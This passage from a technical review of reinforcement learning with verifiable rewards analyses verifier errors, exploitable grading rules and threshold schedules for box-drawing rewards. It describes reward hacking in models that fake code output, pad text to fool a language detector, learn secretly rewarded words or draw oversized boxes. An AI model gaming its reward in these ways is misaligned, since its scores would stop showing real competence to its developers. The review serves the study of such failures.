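*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that verifier errors are dangerous. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. With a set probability, the noise rate, they switched every pass to a failure and every failure to a pass for a whole group of rollouts. With correct results, the model scored 0.890 on separate problems. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that score at noise rates up to 20%, lost about 2 points at 30%, and did substantially worse at 40%. There were only 90 test problems, and given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

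The model can learn from such bad data because the errors partly cancel out. Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, but at 60% of its normal strength. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) generalizes this. If the verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With 10% of wrong answers accepted and 20% of right ones rejected, 70% of the signal remains.

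Both calculations assume that the errors depend only on whether the output is correct. Real verifiers often violate this assumption. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, and the mistake always favours wrong code. Such errors don't cancel out, and a policy can learn to trigger them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeated errors. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task with exact answers, and built specific errors into the verifier. The table shows the share of test questions the models answered correctly in a single attempt.

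| Error in the verifier | OLMo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| No error | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Rejects right answers if a common formula marker appears | 93.0 | 85.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 |
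| Accepts any response containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Repeated rejections did little lasting harm, since the models could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. A verifier that rejects all answers to some type of question does more harm, because the model cannot earn a reward on those questions.

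Repeatedly accepting the same wrong answers was much more damaging. When the verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the right value, nearly every rollout soon earned full reward and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right value was even worse, although the verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers. A model can satisfy the one-sided rule by consistently guessing too high or too low, whichever the rule accepts.

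The two keywords had different effects because the models answered differently when they used them. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly did the arithmetic properly. To use the word "python", the models wrote code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses with the keyword would get from a perfect verifier. If it is negative, rewarding the keyword also rewards worse answers.

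Exploitation also depended on how often a phrase appeared before training. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat the prompt endlessly, with a final accuracy of about 2%. When "let me verify" was rewarded, the model did not exploit it and reached 89%. Exploitation also required the verifier to be consistent. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited it.

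These results resolve most of the apparent conflict. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no behaviour could make a favourable error more likely. The sufficiency proxy and the "python" rule reward a recognisable behaviour every time it occurs. Error rates from different studies also measure different things. The 15% noise in the authorization experiment applied separately to each of ten features, so it affected about 80% of rollouts.

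Researchers still disagree about the effect of random grading errors. Some theoretical work predicts that they only slow learning, in which case more computing power should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* by training two small models on grade-school maths with random grading errors. The loss in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per question. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi's team also found that rejecting right answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. OLMo's results in the table show the same pattern for random errors, but Qwen's show the opposite.

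A model learns to pad its answers if the verifier rewards padding, whereas rejecting correct answers only makes it learn less. For example, if a verifier rejects the only correct rollout in a group, every rollout earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. *TinyV* measures this loss as a drop in the share of prompts whose rollouts earn different rewards.

### How rare can an exploit be?

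An exploit has to turn up by chance before training can amplify it, and Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how often. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. The total reward was

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{visible} + w\,r_{hidden}$$

where r_hidden is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and w sets its weight. In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

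| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training (%) | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16 | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits just take longer to learn. Above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency saved three to five steps. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates. All the percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them.

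In a separate experiment, the company tracked how the word "silver" spread. The word stayed rare at first, then rose to about half of the responses within roughly 20 steps. When the reward is 0 or 1, the rollouts in a group differ most when half of them contain the word, so the training signal is strongest then. Once nearly all of them contain it, the hidden reward stops affecting the updates.

The model ignored "let me verify" even though the phrase started at 5.9%, which seems to contradict the claim that no exploit is too rare. But the two rewards were built differently. Prime Intellect's hidden reward was added to the reward for doing the task, so including the word always raised the total. In the arithmetic experiment, a wrong answer with the rewarded phrase earned 1, the same as a right answer without it, so the model had less to gain from the phrase as it got better at arithmetic.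 Many real exploits work like the rewarded phrase, because a program that fakes its test results earns no more than one that works. They increase the reward mainly on problems the model can't yet solve. One instruction-tuned model in the arithmetic study never wrote "python", so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The task listed conditions, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. When the model earned partial credit for each condition it met, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 58 steps. When it had to meet every condition to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps. In a very easy version, with a single condition that the model already met, this took 47 steps. In the last two versions,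 the visible reward hardly varied between rollouts, so the hidden reward for "silver" accounted for most of the reward differences that GRPO could learn from.

Prime Intellect then banned the letter "v", so writing "silver" broke a rule. The ban made the exploit worse, because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible reward stopped improving and the model optimized the hidden reward instead. Prime Intellect reports only one figure per setting, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the experiments show that a stricter rule can encourage an exploit by making legitimate progress harder.

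## What happened when Vision-R1 tightened its thresholds during training?

A rule that is strict from the start can leave a model with nothing to learn from, and a lenient rule stops teaching once the model can meet it. Under progressive tightening, training begins with a lenient rule and later switches to a stricter one. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, did this for object detection and presented it as a way to prevent reward hacking. They tried it on two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. It helped the stronger model and held back the weaker one. (Huang et al. (2026), in *Vision-R1*, use the same name for an unrelated model that solves maths problems with images.)

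### Three rewards and three thresholds

The training set has 49,000 examples. In 30,000 of them, all from COCO, the model must find every object in a photograph that fits any of the listed categories. In most of the others, it must find either all objects of one named kind or whatever a description refers to.

A program adds up three rewards for each answer. The format reward is 1 if the answer follows the required template and contains well-formed coordinates, and 0 otherwise. The recall reward depends on the share of the correct boxes that the model found. The precision reward depends on the average IoU between the model's boxes and the correct boxes they match, so "precision" here means how closely the boxes fit rather than the share of predictions that are right.

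The recall share and the average IoU each go through a mapping before they count:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < \xi_1 \\ x & \text{if } \xi_1 \le x < \xi_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } x \ge \xi_2 \end{cases}$$

Values below the lower threshold ξ₁ earn nothing, values above the upper threshold ξ₂ earn full reward, and values in between count as they are. Another threshold, ξ₀, is the IoU a box needs before it counts as having found an object. All three thresholds rise once during training:

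| Threshold | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| ξ₀: IoU needed for a box to count | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ξ₁: below this, no reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ξ₂: above this, full reward | 0.75 | 0.9 |

A setting called STEP determines what fraction of training passes before the second phase begins. At 1/2, the thresholds rise halfway through training, and at 1 they never rise.

In the first phase, a model that improves a box's IoU from 0.74 to 0.76 raises its precision reward from 0.74 to 1, and improving the box further, even to a perfect fit, earns nothing more. The second phase raises the IoU needed for full reward to 0.9, but it also raises the minimum IoU that earns any reward to 0.75.

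### The same change for a strong and a weak model

Suppose a prompt asks for one object, and GRPO compares four correctly formatted rollouts that each draw one box. A strong model's boxes have IoUs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.92, and a weaker model's range from 0.52 to 0.70. The table gives the precision reward for each box, with the advantage in brackets.

| Model | IoU of the box | First phase | Second phase |
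|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.78 | 1 (0) | 0.78 (−0.90) |
| Strong | 0.80 | 1 (0) | 0.80 (−0.67) |
| Strong | 0.85 | 1 (0) | 0.85 (−0.09) |
| Strong | 0.92 | 1 (0) | 1 (+1.65) |
| Weak | 0.52 | 0.52 (−1.34) | 0 (0) |
| Weak | 0.58 | 0.58 (−0.45) | 0 (0) |
| Weak | 0.64 | 0.64 (+0.45) | 0 (0) |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.70 (+1.34) | 0 (0) |

The recall reward doesn't change the advantages here. It is 1 for all eight boxes in the first phase, and in the second it is 1 for all the strong model's boxes and 0 for all the weak model's.

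In the first phase, the strong model learns nothing from this prompt because all its boxes earn full reward, a problem called saturation. After the thresholds tighten, the update favours its tightest box. The weak model learns from the prompt at first but gets no signal after the change. *MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) formally describes this loss of signal for medical images, where small lesions and blurred edges make it common.

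The mapping itself causes the strong model's reward to saturate, so tightening the thresholds partly removes a limit that the designers had built in. If the precision reward were simply the IoU, the four boxes would get advantages of −1.06, −0.69, +0.23 and +1.53 from the first step of training, with no need for a second phase.

The change is harsher in crowded photographs, because the model has to find more objects and each box must match its object more closely to count. Suppose a photograph contains five dogs and a model draws four boxes, with IoUs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.60. In the first phase all four count, so the recall share is 0.8 and the average IoU is about 0.76. Both are above 0.75 and earn full reward. In the second phase only the first two boxes count, so the recall share drops to 0.4, which is below the new floor, and the recall reward goes from 1 to 0. To earn any recall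 reward after the change, a model must find at least three quarters of the objects, each with an IoU of at least 0.75.

### The stronger model

Griffon-G-7B could already locate objects fairly well. Its results for object detection were:

| Training | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| Precision reward only | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| No tightening | 39.9 | 56.7 |
| Tightening at one half | 42.1 | 54.2 |

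Without tighter thresholds, the model found noticeably more objects, but its mAP ended slightly below where it started. Compared with that run, tightening the thresholds halfway through training lowered recall by 2.5 points and raised mAP by 2.2 points. Tightening them after one third of training gave an mAP of 41.5.

Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the rewards. Griffon-G's boxes mostly fitted well enough to earn high precision rewards from the beginning, but its recall was lower. Most of the remaining reward was therefore in recall, and the model learned to find more objects without drawing better boxes. Once full reward required a closer fit, the model could again gain reward by improving its boxes.

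A detector can find more objects and still get a lower mAP, and the way mAP treats confidence may be part of the reason. False positives barely lower mAP as long as they rank below the correct boxes, but multimodal language models usually output boxes without the confidences needed to rank them. *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) shows that replacing the confidences of conventional detectors with constant or random values sharply lowered their mAP, because false positives that had been at the bottom of the ranking could now appear anywhere in it.

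In the earlier example with two dogs and a bush, the box around the bush didn't lower average precision at the 0.5 threshold because it came last. If it came first, precision would be 0 after one box, 0.5 after two and 0.67 after three. The standard calculation, described in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), replaces each precision value with the highest one at any greater recall, so average precision would be 0.67 instead of 1. A model that finds extra objects by drawing more boxes can therefore lose as much average precision from the wrong boxes as it gains from the right ones. It is unclear whether Griffon-G did this, because mAP and recall don't measure how many boxes it drew.

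The run with only the precision reward had the opposite bias. It raised mAP by 1.3 points, but the model found fewer objects than before training. This is expected with a reward based on average fit. A model with four boxes at IoUs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55 can raise its average from about 0.78 to 0.85 by leaving out the last one. The recall reward discourages this, and when the thresholds were tightened halfway through training, Griffon-G ended above its starting point on both measures.

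### The weaker model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with a much lower mAP, and tightening the thresholds had the opposite effect on it. AP75 is the same measure as AP50 but with an IoU threshold of 0.75, and AR100 is average recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with up to 100 boxes per photograph.

| Training | mAP | AP50 | AP75 | AR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 29.8 |
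| Tightening at one half | 23.3 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| No tightening | 26.6 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 36.7 |

Training without tightening raised mAP by 8.9 points, and training with it by only 5.6. Griffon-G gained at most 1.9 points. The largest gain in either comparison therefore came from a run with fixed thresholds, so most of the weaker model's improvement from the rewards did not depend on tightening. This doesn't mean that the lenient rule is better in general, because a weaker model has more room to improve.

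According to Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL rarely reached an average precision and recall above 0.75. It couldn't meet the thresholds once they rose, so it learned less in the second half of training. This matches the calculation for the weak model above.

Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation. If the second half had taught the model nothing, the model should have kept the recall it gained in the first half, but its recall ended slightly below where it started. Its boxes also fitted better. AP75 was 79% of AP50 in the tightened run, compared with about 70% in the other run and 69% before training. The model seems to have learned to find fewer objects and outline them more closely, which suits a rule that gives no credit for a loose box. Griffon-G shifted in the same direction, but it lost less recall, and the better fit outweighed the lost objects.

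The two models therefore differ in whether tightening improved mAP, but compared with fixed thresholds, tightening halfway through training lowered recall for both, by 2.5 points for Griffon-G and 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL.

### What the rewards did on other tests

Zhan and colleagues also tested both models on ODINW-13, a collection of 13 smaller detection datasets with subjects such as potholes, raccoons and thermal images. They compared reward training with fine-tuning on the correct answers.

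Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 37.0 to 46.0 with reward training but fell to 35.0 when it was fine-tuned instead. A little over half of the rise came from one dataset, photographs of mushrooms, where the score went from 7.0 to 67.7. Scores on the other 12 datasets still rose by a substantial 4.7 points on average. Griffon-G's average rose from 43.8 to 46.3 with reward training and to 45.3 with fine-tuning, but reward training lowered its score on four of the 13 datasets. About 5,000 of the training examples came from ODINW, so these results don't show how well either model handles unfamiliar subjects.

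The rewards measure only boxes, so training could have damaged other abilities without lowering the rewards. On four tests of questions about images, diagrams and charts, the damage to Qwen2.5-VL was small. Its score rose from 58.8 to 61.0 on one test and fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points on the other three. Fine-tuning lowered all four scores, by as much as 5.3 points.

### Reward hacking or saturation?

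Zhan and colleagues call progressive tightening an effective way to prevent reward hacking. They infer that hacking occurred under the fixed thresholds because Griffon-G's recall rose while its mAP did not. They did not count any particular kind of bad output.

The scores fit reward saturation at least as well as they fit reward hacking. Griffon-G got better at finding objects, which still raised its reward and was part of what the designers wanted. If it stopped tightening its boxes because they already earned full marks, its reward was saturated, but it wasn't hacking the reward. The drop in mAP that would suggest exploitation is 0.3 points, in a comparison with one figure per setting. In the screenshot experiments described earlier, changing the random seed was enough to reverse larger effects.

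The results for the other model, Qwen2.5-VL, don't support the hacking explanation. It trained under the lenient thresholds for an entire run, and all four of its detection scores rose. A stronger model might still have exploited those thresholds in a way that Qwen2.5-VL did not.

Counting the boxes would help settle the question. The case for reward hacking would be much stronger if Griffon-G's extra recall came with many repeated or misplaced boxes, like those Shen and colleagues saw under an mAP reward. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) gives a useful count of this kind for a model trained first by imitation and then with GRPO. In crowded scenes, single large boxes drawn around many objects fell from 20.5% of the model's predictions after imitation training to 3.5% after GRPO.

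The researchers then deleted the large boxes from both models' answers and scored them again with F1. The imitation-trained model's score rose from 44.9 to 56.7, and the GRPO model's rose from 58.3 to 60.0. GRPO's lead shrank from 13.4 points to 3.3, so about three quarters of its apparent benefit in these scenes came from producing fewer of these boxes. Imitation training introduced this behavior and reinforcement learning removed it, which is the reverse of reward hacking, but the same kind of comparison would work for measuring the effect of an exploit.

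### Choosing when to tighten

The evidence for tightening comes from very few settings. For Griffon-G, Zhan and colleagues tried switching to stricter thresholds one third and one half of the way through training. These switches raised mAP by 1.6 and 2.2 points over fixed thresholds. For Qwen2.5-VL, they compared only a switch at the halfway point with fixed thresholds. The two models also differ in more than their skill at locating objects, so comparing them can't establish that this skill decides whether tightening helps, although the arithmetic makes it likely.

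Vision-R1 recommends raising the thresholds partway through training for a strong model, later for a weaker one, and not at all if the model can't reach the required standard with the available data. The advice for weaker models is sensible but goes beyond the results for Qwen2.5-VL, which include no increase later than halfway. It also requires developers to guess before training how good the model will be when the thresholds rise. Yang and colleagues avoid that guess by raising the threshold only once the model's recent boxes reliably meet the current one.

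## When does a stricter threshold help, and when does it stop learning?

GRPO learns from a prompt only if its rollouts earn different rewards. If a box earns 1 for an IoU above the threshold and 0 otherwise, some rollouts must pass and others must fail. Suppose each of G rollouts passes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

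$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 99% when the pass rate p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and only 8% when p is 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so pass rates of 90% and 99% also give 57% and 8%. A threshold that is too strict (reward sparsity) can therefore waste as many groups as one that is too lenient (saturation). As a model improves, its pass rate at any fixed threshold rises, which is the main argument for raising the threshold during training.

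If accuracy improves after the threshold rises, the policy may have had more groups to learn from, or the stricter rule may have stopped it from exploiting bad boxes that the lenient rule accepted. Only the second explanation would mean less reward hacking, and we can't tell them apart from accuracy alone.

Real prompts also differ in difficulty. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) sampled eight boxes for each of 128 hard prompts about series of medical images. Of these boxes, 67.7% had an IoU of at least 0.5. If every prompt were equally hard, all eight boxes would fail on about one prompt in 8,000, but all eight failed on 20 of the 128. On the other 108, about 80% of boxes passed. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would learn nothing from those 20 prompts, even if the threshold suited the rest.

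Partial credit is another way to avoid sparsity. If the reward is the IoU itself, any overlap counts. For boxes that don't overlap at all, *Start Small, Think Big* (2025) uses generalized IoU:

$$\text{gIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{C - U}{C}$$

Here U is the area the two boxes cover together, and C is the area of the smallest box that encloses both. Say the target and the predicted box are both 10 units square. If the prediction is 20 units too far to the right, gIoU is −0.33, and if it is 50 units too far, gIoU is −0.67. The nearer miss scores higher, so the policy can learn from it. The method also orders the training examples from easy to hard, without changing the standard for a good box.

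### Three fixed thresholds

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, report failures at both extremes. Their system finds an object in a video from a description that may include text, speech, sounds and pictures. A model with 7 billion parameters draws a box around the object in one frame, and a separate model turns the box into an outline and follows the object through the video. They trained the first model to draw boxes with the reward

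$$R = 0.8\,F_1 + 0.2\,R_{format}$$

F₁ combines precision and recall. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a target is at least δ. Three runs of 4,000 steps differed only in δ. The segmentation score measures how well the final outlines match the correct ones.

| Threshold δ | Reward during training | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reaches about 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rises from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
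| 0.7 | Stays near 0.20 for 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

According to Ni and colleagues, the run at 0.3 failed because the rule accepted oversized boxes. When a box contains the whole target, its IoU is the target's area divided by the box's area, so at 0.3 a box can be 3.3 times as large as the target and still pass. In the earlier example of a misplaced box around a button, widening the box raised its IoU from 0.25 to 0.45, enough to pass at 0.3 but not at 0.5. In *OPERA*, the second model would then have to outline an object in a box that is mostly background.

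This is the best evidence that a lenient threshold can lead to reward hacking. The reward was high, yet the score was well below the 37.9 that Ni and colleagues report without reinforcement learning. The same 37.9 appears in another of their tables for a version that also lacks two other components, so the full system may have started higher. They also don't report box sizes, which would show directly whether training made the boxes grow.

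The run at the 0.7 threshold shows reward sparsity. A correctly formatted answer earns 0.20 even if none of its boxes pass, so for 1,500 steps the model earned little beyond the format reward. Sparsity explains why a model doesn't improve, but not why this one ended about 17 points below 37.9.

The format reward may explain the rest. When every box fails, small differences in format have their full effect, as the length bonus did in Pradipta's experiments. Another test by Ni and colleagues fits this explanation. With the threshold at 0.5, the score fell from 53.3 to 37.4 when they raised the weight on format from 0.2 to 0.4, and to 25.0 when they raised it to 0.6. They think the model was satisfying the format rule with inaccurate boxes. If so, a threshold that is too strict can also encourage hacking, because the model can then learn only from an easier part of the reward. Similarly, Prime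 Intellect's model learned a secretly rewarded word sooner because it almost never met the conditions of the visible task.

### Raising the threshold on a timetable

Vision-R1 raised its thresholds once. Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *One RL to See Them All*, used three stages in V-Triune, a system that trains one model on eight visual tasks. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. A box above the threshold ε earns its IoU:

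$$r = \begin{cases} \text{IoU} & \text{if } \text{IoU} \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A threshold of 0.99 is so strict that a box 100 pixels square earns no reward if it is a single pixel too far to the right, which gives it an IoU of 0.98. The choice of training examples probably helped the model learn despite this. Ma and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model try each detection and grounding example 16 times, and kept only those on which it earned a total IoU reward between 2 and 10. This removed examples that were much too hard for the model and those it had already mastered.

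To test the timetable, they trained a model of the same size on these examples alone and tracked its score on COCO photographs with several objects. They show the results as curves:

- With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly and later got worse.
- With a fixed threshold of 0.99, it improved steadily but much more slowly.
- A looser timetable of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 levelled off too early.
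- A stricter one of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 slowed the start.

The main timetable did best. It also beat the fixed 0.99 threshold and both alternative timetables on part of OVDEval, the detection test with misleading descriptions.

The decline at 0.5 resembles the failure at 0.3 in *OPERA*, but the two rules reward coarse boxes differently. In V-Triune, Ma and colleagues followed the largest object in several photographs and found that the model's boxes became more accurate, then drifted among several coarse boxes around the object. Under the *OPERA* rule, any box that passes earns as much as a perfect one. V-Triune's rule always gives a coarser box less, so drifting towards coarse boxes lowers the policy's reward, whereas hacking would raise it.

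Ma and colleagues call the problem reward ambiguity, because coarse boxes earn such similar rewards that they give the policy little signal to refine them. Standard GRPO should largely correct for this similarity. Four boxes with IoUs of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as boxes with IoUs of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. So the cause of the decline is still unclear.

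Ma and colleagues also tried a scheduler that adapts the threshold to the model. The threshold starts at 0.5 and moves up one level (usually 0.05) when the share of boxes that pass in a batch exceeds a target, and down one level when the share falls short. With a target of 90%, the threshold stalled around 0.85. With targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too early, and training became unstable because so few boxes earned a reward. This is odd, since the scheduler should have lowered the threshold again as soon as most boxes failed. No setting clearly outperformed the timetable. Ma and colleagues point out that the scheduler still requires choosing a target in place of the stages. They tried no target between 70% and 90%.

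### Raising the threshold when the model is ready

Yang and colleagues designed a more cautious scheduler for medical images. It starts at 0.3, aims for 0.8 and never lowers the threshold. The reward is 1 if a box passes and 0 otherwise. The scheduler looks at the last 30 training steps and raises the threshold τ only if three conditions hold:

$$\bar{r} \ge P, \qquad \sigma \le S, \qquad \overline{\text{IoU}} - \tau \ge 0.10$$

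Here r̄ is the share of boxes that passed, σ measures how much that share varied from step to step, and the last condition requires the average IoU to be at least 0.10 above the threshold. The update is then

$$\tau_{new} = \min(\tau + \delta,\; 0.8)$$

The values of P, S and δ depend on the current threshold. The default settings lead to four increases:

| Current threshold | Boxes that must pass | Maximum σ | Average IoU needed | Next threshold |
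|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After each increase, the scheduler discards the older half of its 30 steps, so results under the old threshold count for less in the next decision.

Yang and colleagues tested this on skin lesion photographs, heel X-rays and thyroid ultrasounds. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways, with three random seeds for each. The table gives the average percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, then the percentage with at least 0.8.

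| Training | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 3.4 | 13.6 / 1.6 | 9.7 / 1.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 64.7 / 18.6 | 66.8 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 10.9 |
| Timetable like V-Triune's | 88.9 / 64.4 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 15.6 |
| IoU as the reward | 92.9 / 69.3 | 74.2 / 11.5 | 57.2 / 21.9 |
| Imitating correct boxes | 90.3 / 74.2 | 92.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 28.7 |
| Performance-based threshold | 94.5 / 76.0 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 66.2 / 29.6 |

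The performance-based threshold beat the fixed one by 23 to 30 points at the 0.5 standard. It beat the timetable by 5.5 points for skin and by more than 20 for the other two. Yang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, but they don't give the timetable's thresholds. V-Triune's final threshold of 0.99 would make little sense for a nodule with a blurred edge. They also evaluated the models at step 1,000, which favours methods that learn quickly.

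Using IoU itself as the reward, with no threshold, beat both the fixed threshold and the timetable on every dataset at the 0.5 standard. For skin lesions, this change accounts for most of the gain over the fixed threshold. For heels, it scored 20 points below the performance-based threshold, and 36 points below at the 0.8 standard. Yang and colleagues think early boxes differ too little in IoU to guide learning, but GRPO magnifies small differences, which is also the problem with the reward ambiguity explanation.

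Ordinary training to imitate correct boxes came within about 4 points of the performance-based threshold everywhere. Yang and colleagues object that a model trained this way gives no reasoning with its box.

The scheduler needs careful tuning. On the skin images, the full method scored 94.96 in the test of its conditions. It scored 82.33 without the requirement that enough boxes pass. No version with a condition removed scored above 90.86, and all of them did worse than using IoU as the reward. Some of the differences are probably noise, since the version with both the stability and IoU conditions scored lower than the versions with either one alone (86.87 and 84.92). A version that raised the threshold from 0.2 toward 0.8 in evenly shrinking steps was nearly as good at the 0.5 standard, with 92.5% for skin, but at the 0.8 standard it fell to 55.7%, below the timetable.

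Rollout group size also mattered, as the formula at the start of this section predicts. The method scored 89.10 on skin images with four rollouts per prompt and 94.46 with eight. Ten rollouts gave no further improvement.

Yang and colleagues set out to reduce sparsity, and their results don't measure hacking, although one of their examples could easily be mistaken for it. With the fixed threshold, the model's box around a heel bone was almost four times as large as the correct one. The coordinates in the paper give an IoU of 0.23, so this box would have earned no reward in training. Their thyroid example for the fixed threshold has an IoU of 0.31 and would also have failed. In these examples, the model hadn't learned to satisfy the rule, let alone exploit it. The performance-based model's boxes have IoUs of 0.84 and 0.53.

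### How large must a gain be?

The random seed used in training can change which reward appears better. *Right Click, Wrong Box* compared two rewards for clicking on screens, one based on what a click does and the other on the drawn box. On ScreenSpot-v2, the first was significantly better with one seed (p = 0.03) and the second with another (p = 0.02), each by about 1.4 points. Averaged over three seeds, their scores differed by 0.08 points.

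Both p-values were misleading because the test compares two finished models on the same questions. It estimates how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it varies between training runs. Changing the seed moved the score by up to 1.3 points with the box reward and up to 2.6 points with the other reward. The paper also reviewed 29 recent studies that use this test, and none reported this variation. In their comparisons with the best earlier model of the same size, the median difference was 1.15 points.

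Variation differs between tasks, and the same models varied by less than a point on two other tests, but these figures still help in judging the size of reported gains. Vision-R1's improvements of 1.6 and 2.2 points from tightening its thresholds are within the range that a change of seed produced, as are several of the differences between Yang and colleagues' method and imitation. Their method's lead over the fixed threshold is far larger, and they repeated it with three seeds. The gaps of about 27 and 32 points in *OPERA* are also too large for ordinary variation, but each comes from a single run, and whether a run collapses can depend on the seed.

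Dukre and colleagues show that the reward can matter little once a model is already good. Their 4-billion-parameter model had learned from worked examples and averaged about 75% IoU on their main test. Further training with IoU as the reward raised its average on a separate set of questions by only 0.06 points over three seeds. A version trained with a threshold-based reward and a more even mix of tasks gained 0.36 points, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.89. This gain disappeared when they changed the prompt format.

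The initial drop of 3 to 5 points after reinforcement learning came from a setting, saved with the trained model, that limited the resolution of its input images. Restoring the original setting eliminated the drop. The error had a larger effect than many of the gains researchers attribute to a better reward.

### Schedules in language training

The nearest equivalent for text is a length budget that shrinks during training. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with rewards for correctness, format and length. The prompt asks the model to use exactly L tokens, and the length reward for a response of ℓ tokens is

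$$R_{len} = \begin{cases} R_{max} \cdot \ell/L & \text{if } \ell \le L \\ R_{max} \cdot (2 - \ell/L) & \text{if } L < \ell \le 2L \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > 2L \end{cases}$$

The budget L starts at 256 tokens and falls every 150 steps, to about 179, 125 and then 87. Hammoud and colleagues compared this with a budget of 87 tokens from the start. Both models ended with responses of just under 90 tokens, but accuracy was 86.20% with the shrinking budget and 82.71% with the fixed one. The original model had scored 83.55% with responses almost three times as long, so the shrinking budget improved accuracy and the fixed one slightly reduced it. In a second experiment with harder problems, accuracy was 43.40% with the shrinking budget and 38.80% with the fixed one, though the paper lists the same 500 problems as both training and test data.

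The pace of tightening mattered most on hard problems. With a single drop from 256 to 87 tokens halfway through training, much like Vision-R1's single switch, the model scored 86.8% on grade-school maths but 9.8% on competition problems. With three gradual drops, it scored 86.2% and 37.4%. Three equal drops of about 56 tokens each raised the competition score to 42.8%. These results come from one model, without repeated seeds, so the small differences mean little.

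A model could game the length reward itself by padding short answers, since a correct answer of 40 tokens earns less than half the length reward when the budget is 87. In another version, any response within the budget earned the full length reward. Average length over five tests then fell from 135 to 94 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from 57.9% to 55.0%, so at least some of the extra text was probably useful. The study measures accuracy and length, neither of which shows how much of a response is padding. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also shrinks its token budget exponentially and targets an exact length, to cut unnecessary reasoning.

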